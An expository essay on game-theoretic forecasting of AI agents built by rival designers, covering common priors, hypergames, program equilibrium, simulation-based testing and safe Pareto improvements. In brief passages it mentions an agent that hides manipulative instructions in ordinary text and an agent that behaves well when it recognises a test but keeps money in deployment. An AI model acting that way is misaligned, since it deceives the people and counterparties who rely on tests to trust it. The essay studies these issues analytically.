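Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, offers a technical reply to this worry. He considers an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the low value has probability 2/3 and a potential buyer thinks it has probability 1/3, so the owner expects 4/3, the buyer expects 5/3, and both would gladly trade at 3/2. They simply disagree, and each knows it. Lipman then builds a different model in which both start out thinking the two values equally likely and reach these same beliefs by learning different things. He makes $2^N$ copies of each value, all equally likely. The owner's information groups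 two low copies with one high copy, so the owner gives the low value probability 2/3. The buyer's information groups one low copy with two high copies. Because the number of copies is finite, some groups don't fit this pattern, but they affect only beliefs about beliefs more than $N$ layers deep, and $N$ can be arbitrarily large.

So if you asked two designers what they believe, what they think the other believes, and so on through any fixed number of layers, their answers would rule out a common prior only if one of them gave zero probability to something the other thought possible. This makes the common-prior assumption harder to refute than it looks, but it doesn't help much with prediction. In the model with $q$, the designers had to agree on a particular number, and Lipman's theorem doesn't imply that they will. The exception also arises when one designer is building something the other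 has never considered.

### The prior selection problem

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) applies this to AI agents that different developers deploy independently. The developers have to settle on both an equilibrium and a prior for their agents to use about one another's private information, and a mismatch can lead to very bad outcomes.

In his example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens to do great damage if the Target refuses. The Threatener may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat. An uncommitted agent can make the same threat at no loss to itself, so we can assume that the Target learns nothing from it. Suppose the Target loses 3 if it yields and 10 if the threat is carried out. If its credence (its degree of belief) in a real commitment is $c$, it loses $10c$ on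 average by refusing, so it should yield only if $c$ is above 0.3.

With a common prior, the Threatener knows $c$. If $c$ is 0.5, the Target yields. If $c$ is 0.2, a committed Threatener foresees a refusal and makes no threat, because carrying one out would hurt it too. The damage is avoided in both cases. Suppose instead that the Target's credence is 0.2 but the Threatener thinks it is 0.5. The Threatener makes the threat because it expects the Target to accept a loss of 3 over an expected loss of 5. But the Target's expected loss from refusing is only 2, so it refuses. The committed Threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

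A common prior prevents every such disaster here partly because the Target has no private information. If the Target had its own evidence about the Threatener's commitment, the Threatener couldn't be sure of $c$ even with a common prior. The Threatener might expect one Target in five to refuse and still think the threat worth making. The common prior would still remove the systematic error, which is important, but some threats would end in damage even though nobody had made a mistake.

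Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their agents will form beliefs in high-stakes encounters. They might choose a measure of how well a credence fits the data both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the credence that fits best. Averaging the agents' reported credences would not work, because the Target would gain by understating its own. The proposal seems sensible where developers are willing to talk, but it changes little about predicting what independent designers will do, since designers who can agree on a prior could presumably agree on a message format too.

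### When more data doesn't help

Designers may not end up with the same beliefs, even after watching each other's agents for a long time. Clifton explains why in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. Two different models of a rival can predict the same behavior in every situation so far but different behavior in the next one.

Clifton uses the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a share of a pot and a Responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, perhaps because they hate unfairness or want a reputation for refusing bad deals. In Clifton's model, offers below 0.4 of the pot count as unfair. The Responder suffers a loss $F$ from accepting an unfair offer $s$ and expects a future gain $I$ from rejecting it, so it accepts only if $s$ exceeds $F + I$.

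One Responder might care mostly about fairness, with $F = 0.15$ and $I = 0.05$, and another mostly about reputation, with $F = 0.05$ and $I = 0.15$. The sum is 0.2 for both, so they accept and reject exactly the same offers, and a Proposer couldn't tell them apart even after watching a million of these games. Now the Proposer meets the fairness-minded Responder in a single game that both know will never be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so this Responder accepts anything above 0.15. If the Proposer is 90% sure that the Responder cares mostly about reputation, it can keep about 0.85 by offering slightly more than 0.15. An offer just above 0.05, which only the reputation-minded Responder would accept, is worth about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, the Responder rejects it, and neither gets anything.

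This needs a rather extreme prior. The gamble pays only if the Proposer is more than about 89% sure of the wrong model, so Clifton's 90% barely suffices, and he says himself that he tilted the scales. With even odds the Proposer makes the safe offer. Still, the underlying problem seems to me a real one for designers — 

an agent that has turned down low offers on a platform with public ratings may behave quite differently on a platform without them. Rivals also have reasons to hide what drives their agents, and the more layers of belief a designer tries to model, the more models will fit the same record. A designer that can buy access to the rival's agent and test it where reputation can't matter would escape the problem.

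### Designs missing from the table

Harsanyi's model can handle some doubts about what a rival can do. If a firm isn't sure whether its rival has a certain strategy, the analyst adds the strategy to the table and gives the types of rival that lack it a payoff so low that they would never use it. This works for any design the firm can name. But Harsanyi builds the list of strategies from every strategy that any player thinks possible, and assumes that all the players know the list. On that assumption, Designer 1 would know about the price tool as soon as Designer 2 had thought of it.

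*Hypergames* (Bennett, 1980) develops a model of conflict that does without this assumption. In a hypergame, each player acts on a private version of the game, which may leave out choices or players, or get somebody's preferences wrong. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors when one player doesn't know about scissors. That player will always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. An opponent who realizes this will choose scissors and win every time. Hypergame theorists call this a strategic surprise, and their classic application is to the fall of France in 1940.

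The opponent has an advantage only if it realizes that the two players see different games. Trencsenyi and colleagues call it a first-level hypergame if no player realizes this and a second-level hypergame if at least one does. At the first level, the opponent would assume an ordinary game of rock-paper-scissors and choose each move a third of the time.

Now suppose that Designer 1 has never thought of a price tool. Its private game is the top half of the table, where the only equilibrium is two cheap models and Designer 1 gets 4.62. Designer 2 sees the whole table and deploys a cheap model with the tool, so Designer 1 gets 3.90, 0.72 less than it expected. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, calls an outcome a weak hypergame equilibrium if each player's choice belongs to a Nash equilibrium of that player's own private game, and a strong one if the whole outcome is a Nash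 equilibrium in every private game. The outcome here is weak but not strong, because Designer 1's game doesn't include the tool.

This describes the surprise well, but an analyst can predict it only by knowing what each designer has failed to think of. Trencsenyi mostly starts from an outcome that looks irrational, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and has a computer search for private games that would make it rational. With no limits on the private games, the search can always succeed, because one can give each player a game in which the observed outcome is its favorite. That may help explain a decision afterwards, which was the original purpose of hypergame theory, but it's of little use for forecasting because it can explain any outcome.

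### How a surprise changes the game

After losing 0.72 to a tool it had never heard of, Designer 1 will see the game differently next time. This doesn't change its choice in the original example, because the cheap model is still dominant. But suppose Designer 1 could also send a human negotiator and earn 4.2. Before the surprise, it expects 4.62 from a cheap agent, so it deploys one and gets 3.90. After the surprise, it sends the human. Designer 2 gained 0.05 by using the tool, but it can no longer bargain with Designer 1's agent.

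Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, gives an example with the same structure. A principal can do a job herself or delegate it, and doesn't know that her agent has an extra option that gives him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he uses the option, and from then on she does the job herself. Schipper points out that all the solution concepts in the literature predict this first round. But he objects to calling it an equilibrium, because players should be able to settle into an equilibrium, and here delegating reveals the option that makes delegating no longer rational. *Hypergames 101* similarly distinguishes equilibria that preserve a hypergame from those that destroy it by revealing something unexpected.

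Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, had already built games in which players are aware of different actions. They predict play by rationalizability instead of equilibrium. Each player reasons about the others' rationality using only the parts of the game it is aware of. Schipper's paper adds what happens between rounds. He separates learning, in which a player rules out possibilities it had already considered, from discovery, in which it adds possibilities it had not. After each round, each player's view of the game expands to include whatever it has just seen, and the players play rationally in the expanded game. Awareness can only grow, and the number of possible actions is finite, so the process must end in what Schipper calls a self-confirming game, in which the players discover nothing new.

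The players may still be unaware of things when they get there. In a richer version of Schipper's example, the principal has a second action that would make both players better off, but the agent doesn't know about it. It becomes available only if he first makes a move that looks bad to him, so he never makes it and never finds out. The principal would like to tell him, but she has no way to do so in the game. Two designers could get stuck like this if one firm's agent had a useful feature that appeared only when the other firm's agent did something its designer saw no reason to try.

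A designer may also reveal an option on purpose. Schipper considers the Battle of the Sexes, the game behind the message-format example, with an outside option that Player 2 doesn't know about. In the designers' version, Designer 1 can send a human negotiator instead of an agent and get 4. If it sends an agent anyway, it must be hoping for the 5 it gets when both sides use free language, because the structured format would give it only 3. Designer 2 can draw this conclusion, and will then choose free language, only if it knows about the human. Designer 1 therefore benefits from sending the human once, where Designer 2 can see it, and sending an agent the next time.

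Schipper's theory forecasts play both before and after the surprise, which is more than Nash equilibrium does, but the later forecast relies on some strong assumptions. The theory assumes that players understand how a newly discovered action will affect their own payoffs as soon as they see it. Schipper defends this assumption but notes that Röntgen did not immediately realize that X-rays were harmful, and a firm that first encounters a rival's new tool may be in a similar position. The theory also assumes that players care only about the current round, so nobody experiments in order to learn. Finally, it assumes that the full set of possible actions never changes, but suppliers keep releasing new models, each of which can move the equilibrium before designers have finished discovering the old ones.

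A designer may also doubt whether its rival has noticed every option already in the table, but this is less serious. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Bayesian games with unawareness and unawareness perfection*, prove that a Nash equilibrium is robust to unawareness of actions if and only if it is not weakly dominated. A choice is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The equilibria in both running examples pass this test. But the result covers only actions the analyst has listed, so it does not show that an equilibrium is robust to a design missing from the table.

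### False beliefs that nothing contradicts

Once designers stop being surprised, they may settle on their agents while some of their beliefs are still wrong. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a state in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if a player did something different.

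Designer 1 now sends a human negotiator because it expects Designer 2 to use the price tool. If the tool becomes a tenth more expensive, Designer 2 will no longer use it, and Designer 1 could earn 4.62 instead of 4.2 by going back to its cheap agent. But Designer 1 never sends the agent, so it never finds out. The designers' plans then do not form a Nash equilibrium, because Designer 1 is not making its best reply to what Designer 2 would really do. An observer couldn't tell, because the same behavior would occur in a Nash equilibrium in which Designer 2 did plan to use the tool. Such an equilibrium is possible because a plan that Designer 2 never has to carry out doesn't affect its payoff.

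With three designers, the outcome can differ from every Nash equilibrium. Suppose Designers 1 and 2 each earn 1 as long as both keep their old agents. If either switches, Designer 3's agent, which cannot detect which one switched, reacts in one of two ways. One reaction gives 3 to Designer 1 and nothing to Designer 2, and the other does the opposite. Designers 1 and 2 each expect the reaction that gives them nothing, so neither switches and neither learns that one of them is wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, they would have to hold the same belief about Designer 3, so their expected payoffs from switching would add up to 3. At least one of them would then expect 1.5 or more and would switch.

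Levine and Fudenberg also looked for conditions on beliefs that would guarantee a Nash outcome, but *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems.

Self-confirming equilibrium gives forecasters a reason to expect designers to keep their current designs, even when a better one is available. It does not predict when a trial or accident will expose a false belief, and it is little help in predicting what designers will choose afterwards. Schipper proves that discovery by rational players can always lead to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium of the full game, and designers can reach it while still unaware of each other's best options.

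### A type for the unknown

A designer using Bayesian equilibrium could allow for rivals it hasn't thought of by adding one more type, "unknown design", and giving it a probability of, say, 10%. The equations would then work as before, but every type needs payoffs, and it is hard to see how the designer would work these out for a design it hasn't thought of.

In the message-format example, suppose Designer 1 sees a 40% chance that its rival uses free language, a 50% chance that it uses the structured format and a 10% chance that it uses an unknown design. Free language is better than the structured format by 7 against a rival that uses free language and worse by 5 against one that uses the structured format, so the known designs favor free language by 0.4 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.3. If $d$ is the advantage of free language against the unknown design, Designer 1 should choose free language when $0.3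 + 0.1d$ is positive, which is when $d$ is above −3. Against an agent that can read both formats, Designer 1 would get 5 with free language and 3 with the structured format, so $d$ would be 2. Against an agent that hides manipulative instructions in ordinary text, $d$ might be −7. Designer 1's decision therefore depends on which of these agents it has in mind, but if it already has one in mind, the design is no longer unknown.

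The catch-all type doesn't change Designer 1's choice in the bargaining-tool example. The cheap model beats the expensive one by at least 0.93 against every known design. With a 10% chance of an unknown design, the expensive model would have to be better against that design by more than 8 to change the choice, and the payoffs in the table are all around 2 to 5. So the reply works when one choice is much better than the others, but in that case the designer hardly needs to forecast its rival's design.

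Schipper meets the same difficulty when he lets players suspect that they are missing something. He adds placeholder actions called "something" and "another thing" to the game, and says he has no theory of what they are worth. In one example, a player can leave at once with 4 or make a move that seems to be worth only 3 but might reveal a new option. The player has a reason to investigate if he thinks "something" is worth more than 4, and leaves without finding out if he thinks it is worth less, so the prediction depends on a number that the analyst has made up.

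An equilibrium also has to specify what the unknown rival will do, and that behavior has to be a best reply to the other designers. Nobody can work out that best reply without knowing the rival's payoffs. When an unforeseen rival appears, Designer 1 learns only that its 10% event has happened, and it still has to write a new table. Including the catch-all type doesn't let anyone predict what the rival will do, but it can usefully make a designer more cautious beforehand. Robust choice is the study of that kind of caution.

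### Forecasting a rival without equilibrium

A designer can also use adversarial risk analysis to forecast its rival's choice without assuming equilibrium. The designer models the decision as the rival might see it, assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know, such as the rival's costs and beliefs, and works out the rival's best choice in each case. This gives a probability for each choice the rival might make, and the designer then chooses its own best reply. The method doesn't require the designer and the rival to have a common prior or correct beliefs about each other.

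*Multipolar Security Cooperation Planning* (Caballero, Gharst and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to military aid. The United States and a competitor each offer assistance to a third country, which picks the offer that suits it best. The planner models the parties' interests and its own uncertainty about them, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Caballero and colleagues consider this better than the ad hoc planning that American defense organizations use now. They illustrate the calculation with an invented Air Force case, which can't show that the forecasts would be accurate.

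In the message-format example, Designer 1 knows that Designer 2 will use free language only if its own credence that Designer 1 will do so is above 7/12. If Designer 1 knows nothing about this credence and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that Designer 2 chooses free language is exactly 5/12, which leaves Designer 1 indifferent between the formats. If Designer 1 has some reason to think that the credence is at least 0.2, and treats the values from there to 1 as equally likely, the chance rises to about 52%. Free language is then worth about 1.6 to Designer 1 and the structured format about 0.4.

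But Designer 2 can do the same analysis. If it has the mirror-image belief about Designer 1, it will value the structured format at about 1.6 and choose it. The formats then clash, and both designers lose 2. Adversarial risk analysis is advice to one designer, and if both follow it, nothing ensures that their forecasts are compatible.

*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* notes that the relation between Harsanyi's equilibrium and this more one-sided kind of decision analysis has long been controversial. An obvious objection is that Designer 1 treats Designer 2's beliefs as a quantity to estimate, even though Designer 2 forms those beliefs by thinking about Designer 1. A complete analysis would require Designer 1 to model how Designer 2 models Designer 1, and so on. Harsanyi introduced types to avoid this regress. In practice, the analyst stops after a layer or two and guesses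 the rest.

A supporter of adversarial risk analysis can answer that the common prior is also a guess, and that it is better to guess openly, where others can argue about it. This is a fair answer when the aim is to advise one designer, who may have good evidence about a particular rival. It is less helpful for predicting what all the designers will do, because that requires knowing each designer's guesses. Both adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian equilibrium can give probabilities only to designs that somebody has thought to include.

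## Choosing a design without a forecast of the rival

A designer that can't trust any forecast of its rival can look for a design that does tolerably well whatever the rival does, or try to change the situation so that it has less to guess. Either way, it may end up with a design that Nash equilibrium would not predict, even if it knows every payoff and makes no mistake.

### Worst cases and regrets

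The simplest cautious rule is maximin. The designer finds the worst payoff each design could bring and picks the design whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_{a_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}}\ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Minimax regret looks at missed gains instead. The regret of a design against a particular rival design is the difference between what the best reply would have earned and what the chosen design earns. The designer picks the design whose largest possible regret is smallest:

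$$\min_{a_i}\ \max_{a_{-i}}\ \Big[\max_{a_i'} u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\Big].$$

Studies of learning use a related quantity that averages regret over many rounds, but here the designer chooses only once.

In the bargaining-tool example, both rules lead to the Nash equilibrium. A dominant design is always a best reply, so it never causes regret, and its worst payoff is at least as high as any other design's.

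In the message-format example, maximin doesn't help a designer that has to pick one format, because either format can end in −2. Minimax regret leads Designer 1 to pick free language. Its regret with that format is at most 5, since it might get −2 when the structured format would have earned 3. With the structured format, its regret could reach 7, since it might get −2 when free language would have earned 5. By the same calculation, Designer 2 picks the structured format, and both lose 2. An observer who knew that both designers followed this rule should predict this mismatch, which is not an equilibrium.

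Under minimax regret, discovering a design that the designer won't use can also change which of the other designs it chooses. Suppose Designer 1 discovers a third design that earns 6 against the structured format but −10 against free language. It won't use this design, because its regret could be 15. But the new design raises the largest possible regret from choosing free language to 8, because Designer 1 might get −2 when it could have had 6. The largest regret from choosing the structured format is still 7, so Designer 1 switches to the structured format. To predict its choice, an observer would need to know every design on its list, including the ones it rejects. Both rules also depend on the designer's list of rival designs, and neither protects it from a rival design it hasn't thought of.

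### Comparing a guarantee with an equilibrium

A designer can guarantee itself a higher expected payoff by choosing at random. If Designer 1 uses free language with probability 5/12, it expects 11/12 whichever format Designer 2 picks. It expects the same payoff in the mixed equilibrium, where it uses free language with probability 7/12. But the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that payoff, because Designer 1 would expect only 1/12 if Designer 2 were certain to pick the structured format.

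Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, proves that this result holds more generally. He considers games with two players and two choices each, in which no choice is dominated and a player's two choices never give it the same payoff against a given choice by the other. If a player's best guarantee in such a game requires randomizing, it equals the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The player can then secure the equilibrium payoff without relying on the other player's rationality. In the message-format example this guarantee is modest, since the mixed equilibrium is the worst of the three for both designers.

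In larger games the guarantee may fall short of the equilibrium payoff, and competitive safety analysis measures the gap. In Tennenholtz's main example, many users each choose between a fast and a slow communication line, and the users of a line share its capacity equally. A lone user gets $X$ from the fast line and $\alpha X$ from the slow line, where $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 1. With $n$ users, there is one equilibrium where they split between the lines in proportion to the lines' speeds, so each gets about $X(1+\alpha)/n$.

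Now suppose one user ignores the others and picks the fast line with probability $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ and the slow line otherwise. The worst case for this user is an even split of everyone else between the lines, which leaves it with about $4\alpha X/((1+\alpha)n)$. Divided by the equilibrium payoff, this is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2},$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = 1/2$, where it equals 8/9. When there are many users, then, a user can secure at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff without forecasting anyone.

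Designers can't count on such a good ratio in other games. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, Tennenholtz's guarantee falls to about 37% of the equilibrium payoff as the number of bidders grows. That figure assumes bidders know the probability distribution of one another's valuations. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* reports that no useful guarantee exists in auctions for advertising space if bidders know one another's valuations, because the shortfall grows with the number of bidders. Where guarantees are poor, Tennenholtz suggests predicting an opponent's behavior from how it played other games and responding to that prediction, so the designer again needs a forecast.

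Tennenholtz, who co-wrote the position paper that treats Nash equilibrium as the benchmark prediction, recommends safety strategies as advice. In *Competitive Safety Analysis* he doesn't claim that people follow them, and he calls Nash equilibrium the most powerful concept for predicting actions. Yet in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* he says that an agent can justify its equilibrium strategy only by assuming that the others are committed to theirs, which he calls "an unreasonably strong assumption". These views are compatible, but only if the prediction is based on something other than what each designer has reason to do, such as evidence that designers settle into equilibria through experience.

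### A translator in the message-format example

Caution can lead a designer away from the obvious equilibria. Suppose, in an invented variant of the message-format example (not from Madmon and Tennenholtz), that Designer 2 can buy a translator that handles either format and costs 1.

| | Designer 2: free language | Designer 2: structured | Designer 2: translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: free language** | (5, 3) | (-2, -2) | (5, 2) |
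| **Designer 1: structured** | (-2, -2) | (3, 5) | (3, 4) |

The translator is not part of any equilibrium in which both designers make a definite choice. If Designer 2 buys it, Designer 1 does best with free language, but then Designer 2 would do better to use free language too and save the 1 that the translator costs.

Designer 2 doesn't know what Designer 1 will do. If it thinks Designer 1 will use free language with probability $p$ and the structured format otherwise, its expected payoff is $5p - 2$ from free language, $5 - 7p$ from the structured format and $4 - 2p$ from the translator. The translator is best whenever $p$ is between 1/5 and 6/7, so Designer 2 should choose another design only if it is more than 80% sure that Designer 1 will use the structured format or more than about 86% sure that it will use free language.

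The cautious rules select the translator. It never earns less than 2, while either format can lose 2. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 7 for free language and 5 for the structured format. Randomizing can't reduce that regret, but it can slightly raise the minimum expected payoff. A designer that used free language with probability 2/7 and the translator otherwise would expect 16/7, or about 2.29, whichever format the rival used.

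An observer who knows only that Designer 2 is unsure of its rival should therefore predict that it will choose the translator. If Designer 1 reasons the same way, it will use free language, and the designers will get 5 and 2. This seems the most plausible outcome between strangers, although it isn't an equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out the translator, which appears in a mixed equilibrium. There, Designer 1 uses free language with probability 1/5, Designer 2 buys the translator with probability 5/7, and each otherwise uses the structured format. Free language and the translator therefore occur together with a probability of only 1/7. Designer 2 also buys the translator for a different reason than a designer without a forecast, who buys it because they don't know Designer 1's probabilities. In the equilibrium, Designer 2 knows those probabilities and is indifferent between the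 translator and the structured format.

If the translator cost 4, Designer 2 would get −1 against free language and 1 against the structured format. The worst payoff would still be better than −2, and the largest regret, 4, would still be below 5. A designer that followed either rule and didn't randomize would therefore buy the translator. Yet no belief about Designer 1 would justify this choice. Even at $p = 7/12$, the belief most favorable to the translator, it would average −1/6, while either format would average 11/12. Cautious rules can thus lead a designer to a choice that isn't rationalizable, so an observer trying to predict the choice has to know whether the designer is following such a rule or acting on an unrevealed belief.

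### Programs that read each other's code

Designer 2 pays for the translator only because it can't see what Designer 1 has deployed. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows what changes when players submit programs that can read each other, which is the case Hadfield and Koh raise. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium.

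The same device supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz defines a player's threat point as the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. He proves that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least their threat point. The programs carry out the agreed strategies when all the texts match and punish any player whose text differs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's threat point is 1, so there is also an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, with average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium.

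In the message-format example, each designer's threat point is 11/12. The original game has three equilibria, but the game between programs has infinitely many. In one of them, each program independently uses free language nine times in ten, and the designers' average payoffs are 3.72 and 2.12. Both designers would prefer that both programs always use free language, but neither can bring this about by changing only its own program. Reading code makes good outcomes possible, but a designer now has to guess which program its rival will submit, and an observer has more equilibria to choose from.

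Matching texts exactly is also impractical. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two firms' agents may need different code for their different tasks, and then these programs would defect against each other. Researchers have proposed less fragile programs. One searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Another cooperates outright with probability 1% and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another, but the chain ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always defected against this program would get an average payoff of only 1.03.

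Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full access to the opponent's code "a strong descriptive assumption". A designer may be able to query a rival's agent without seeing its internal workings, or may know only which company's model it runs on. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. If the distribution identifies the opponent exactly, the game is Tennenholtz's. If it is the same for every opponent, the programs can't react to each other and the game is the original one. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

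Language models may make it easier to write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents built on language models wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of a rival's code because exact methods are hard to use in practice. An approximate interpreter can handle code that differs from its own, but it can also misread a cooperative program and punish it.

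### Testing the rival's agent

A designer with access to its rival's agent could run it in a simulation to see what it does. In the message-format example, suppose Designer 1 believes there is a 5/12 chance that Designer 2 uses free language, so either format gives Designer 1 an expected payoff of 11/12. If a test reveals Designer 2's format, Designer 1 can match it and expect 46/12, so the test is worth up to 35/12, or about 2.92. Designer 2 also benefits if it knows that Designer 1 will test, because it can deploy the structured format, let Designer 1 discover and match it, and get 5. But if each designer waits to test the other's finished agent before choosing its own design, neither will ever choose.

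Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) study a harder case in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, in which the designer needs to know whether it can trust the rival's agent. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, earning each of them $20,000, or steal the loan. Without a test, the robot's best move is to steal, so Alice refuses to lend and both get nothing. If Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do, she can't do so every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send an honest robot and she could save the fee by trusting it. With these payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which Alice tests 80% of the time and otherwise lends without testing, while Bob sends a robot that steals 2% of the time. Alice then averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

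This fails if the robot acts at random and the test reveals only its probabilities. Bob can then send a robot that cooperates just over 83.3% of the time. If Alice tested it, she would still lend because she would expect a tiny profit, but that profit wouldn't cover the $2,000 fee. She therefore has no reason to test. Without a test, Bob has no reason to send a cooperative robot, so Alice refuses to lend.

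Giving Alice a safer option can make the deal worthwhile for both her and Bob. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which earns her and Bob $10,000 each if it cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it steals. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch to partial trust after a test, and Bob would earn less. This gives Bob a reason to keep the robot cooperating about 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust earns Alice almost $5,900, enough to pay for the test. In this equilibrium, Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always steals, but both make a profit if testing is cheap enough.

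Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities never helps if the tested agent can see the other player's move before acting. They also note that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when testing becomes possible. So even if designers can test each other's agents, an observer can't assume that they will, or that they will reach a better outcome.

Testing also assumes that the agent will behave the same way in deployment. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an agent that has just received money and can't tell whether it is in a simulation. It might return some of the money in case the other player is running the simulation to decide whether to trust it. That uncertainty can support cooperation, but an agent that could recognize a test might return the money during the test and keep it in deployment.

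### Safe Pareto improvements

Designers who can make binding agreements might agree on a format, but each may refuse any deal that gives it less than it hopes to get by insisting on its own preference. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for agreements that both sides can accept without settling whose hopes are right. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original, however the agents would have played it.

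In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries claim the same desert and leave the decision to representatives. Each representative can demand the desert or give way, with or without an army. Having an army is dominant, so if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can instead instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The representatives then face the same incentives as before and should make the same demands, but nobody dies if the demands clash. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that can read each other can carry out this arrangement in equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each player at least its threat-point payoff.

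The argument assumes that removing strictly dominated choices does not change what the agents do, and that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one becomes the other after renaming the choices and rescaling each player's payoffs. The second assumption is more doubtful. People often coordinate on a choice because of its name, as Schelling's focal points illustrate, so renaming the choices could change which one stands out. An agent built on a language model might also be sensitive to wording.

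The countries also need to know that the representatives really treat a clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this requires the representatives' decision-making to be highly transparent. They propose promises that others can check afterwards. The players first play a token game, in which each privately writes down a choice and then reveals it. A contract made beforehand specifies what they must do in the real game for each pair of choices.

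*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to these contracts. Its results imply that payments between the two designers can't produce a safe improvement in the message-format example. Both matching cells already give the highest possible total, 8, so neither designer can gain in those cells unless the other loses. Each designer's payoffs of 5 and 3 must therefore stay the same. Since the new game may only rescale each designer's old payoffs, fixing two of them fixes the rest, including the −2 from a clash.

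The designers can solve this problem by selling a security to an outside buyer in advance. They agree that their agents will always use free language, which produces a total of 8. They then play the token game and make payments so that each designer ends up with what its token would have earned in the original game. If the tokens match, nothing is left over. If they clash, each designer ends up with −2, and the remaining 12 goes to whoever holds the security.

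Suppose the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, in which the tokens clash about 51% of the time, and pays the security's full expected value of about 6.17. Each designer receives half, about 3.08. If they play that equilibrium, they average another 11/12 from the tokens, for a total of exactly 4 each. If they would have matched anyway, they still keep the buyer's money. They can't keep the 12 themselves after a clash, because clashing would then be harmless and each would have more reason to insist on its own format. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the buyer can't influence the designers and that the designers don't learn the price before choosing their tokens, since they might infer from it how likely others think a clash is.

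To estimate how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine choices per player. Token games with payments between the players allowed safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one improvement, because the players could divide the gains in more ways. Designers who can't agree on a format may therefore also fail to agree on a contract.

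*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they look for an outcome that is better for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, reports in its research agenda that, under certain assumptions, this leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. In the message-format example, each designer would then be sure of at least 3.

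With that safety net, a designer can't do worse than 3, so it is tempted to insist on its favorite format. A rival that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents should make the same demands whether or not the other side has agreed to renegotiate. The existing proof also assumes that each agent can check what the other would have demanded in different circumstances, and that neither expects those who opt out to bargain harder against it. Designers could also lose the option to renegotiate if their agents commit early to demands that rule it out.

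Another objection, which the agenda attributes to Oesterheld, is that a safe improvement is guaranteed to be better only than the strategies it started from. Designers might have an even better strategy available, so the guarantee alone isn't enough to show that they should adopt the improvement or to predict that they will.

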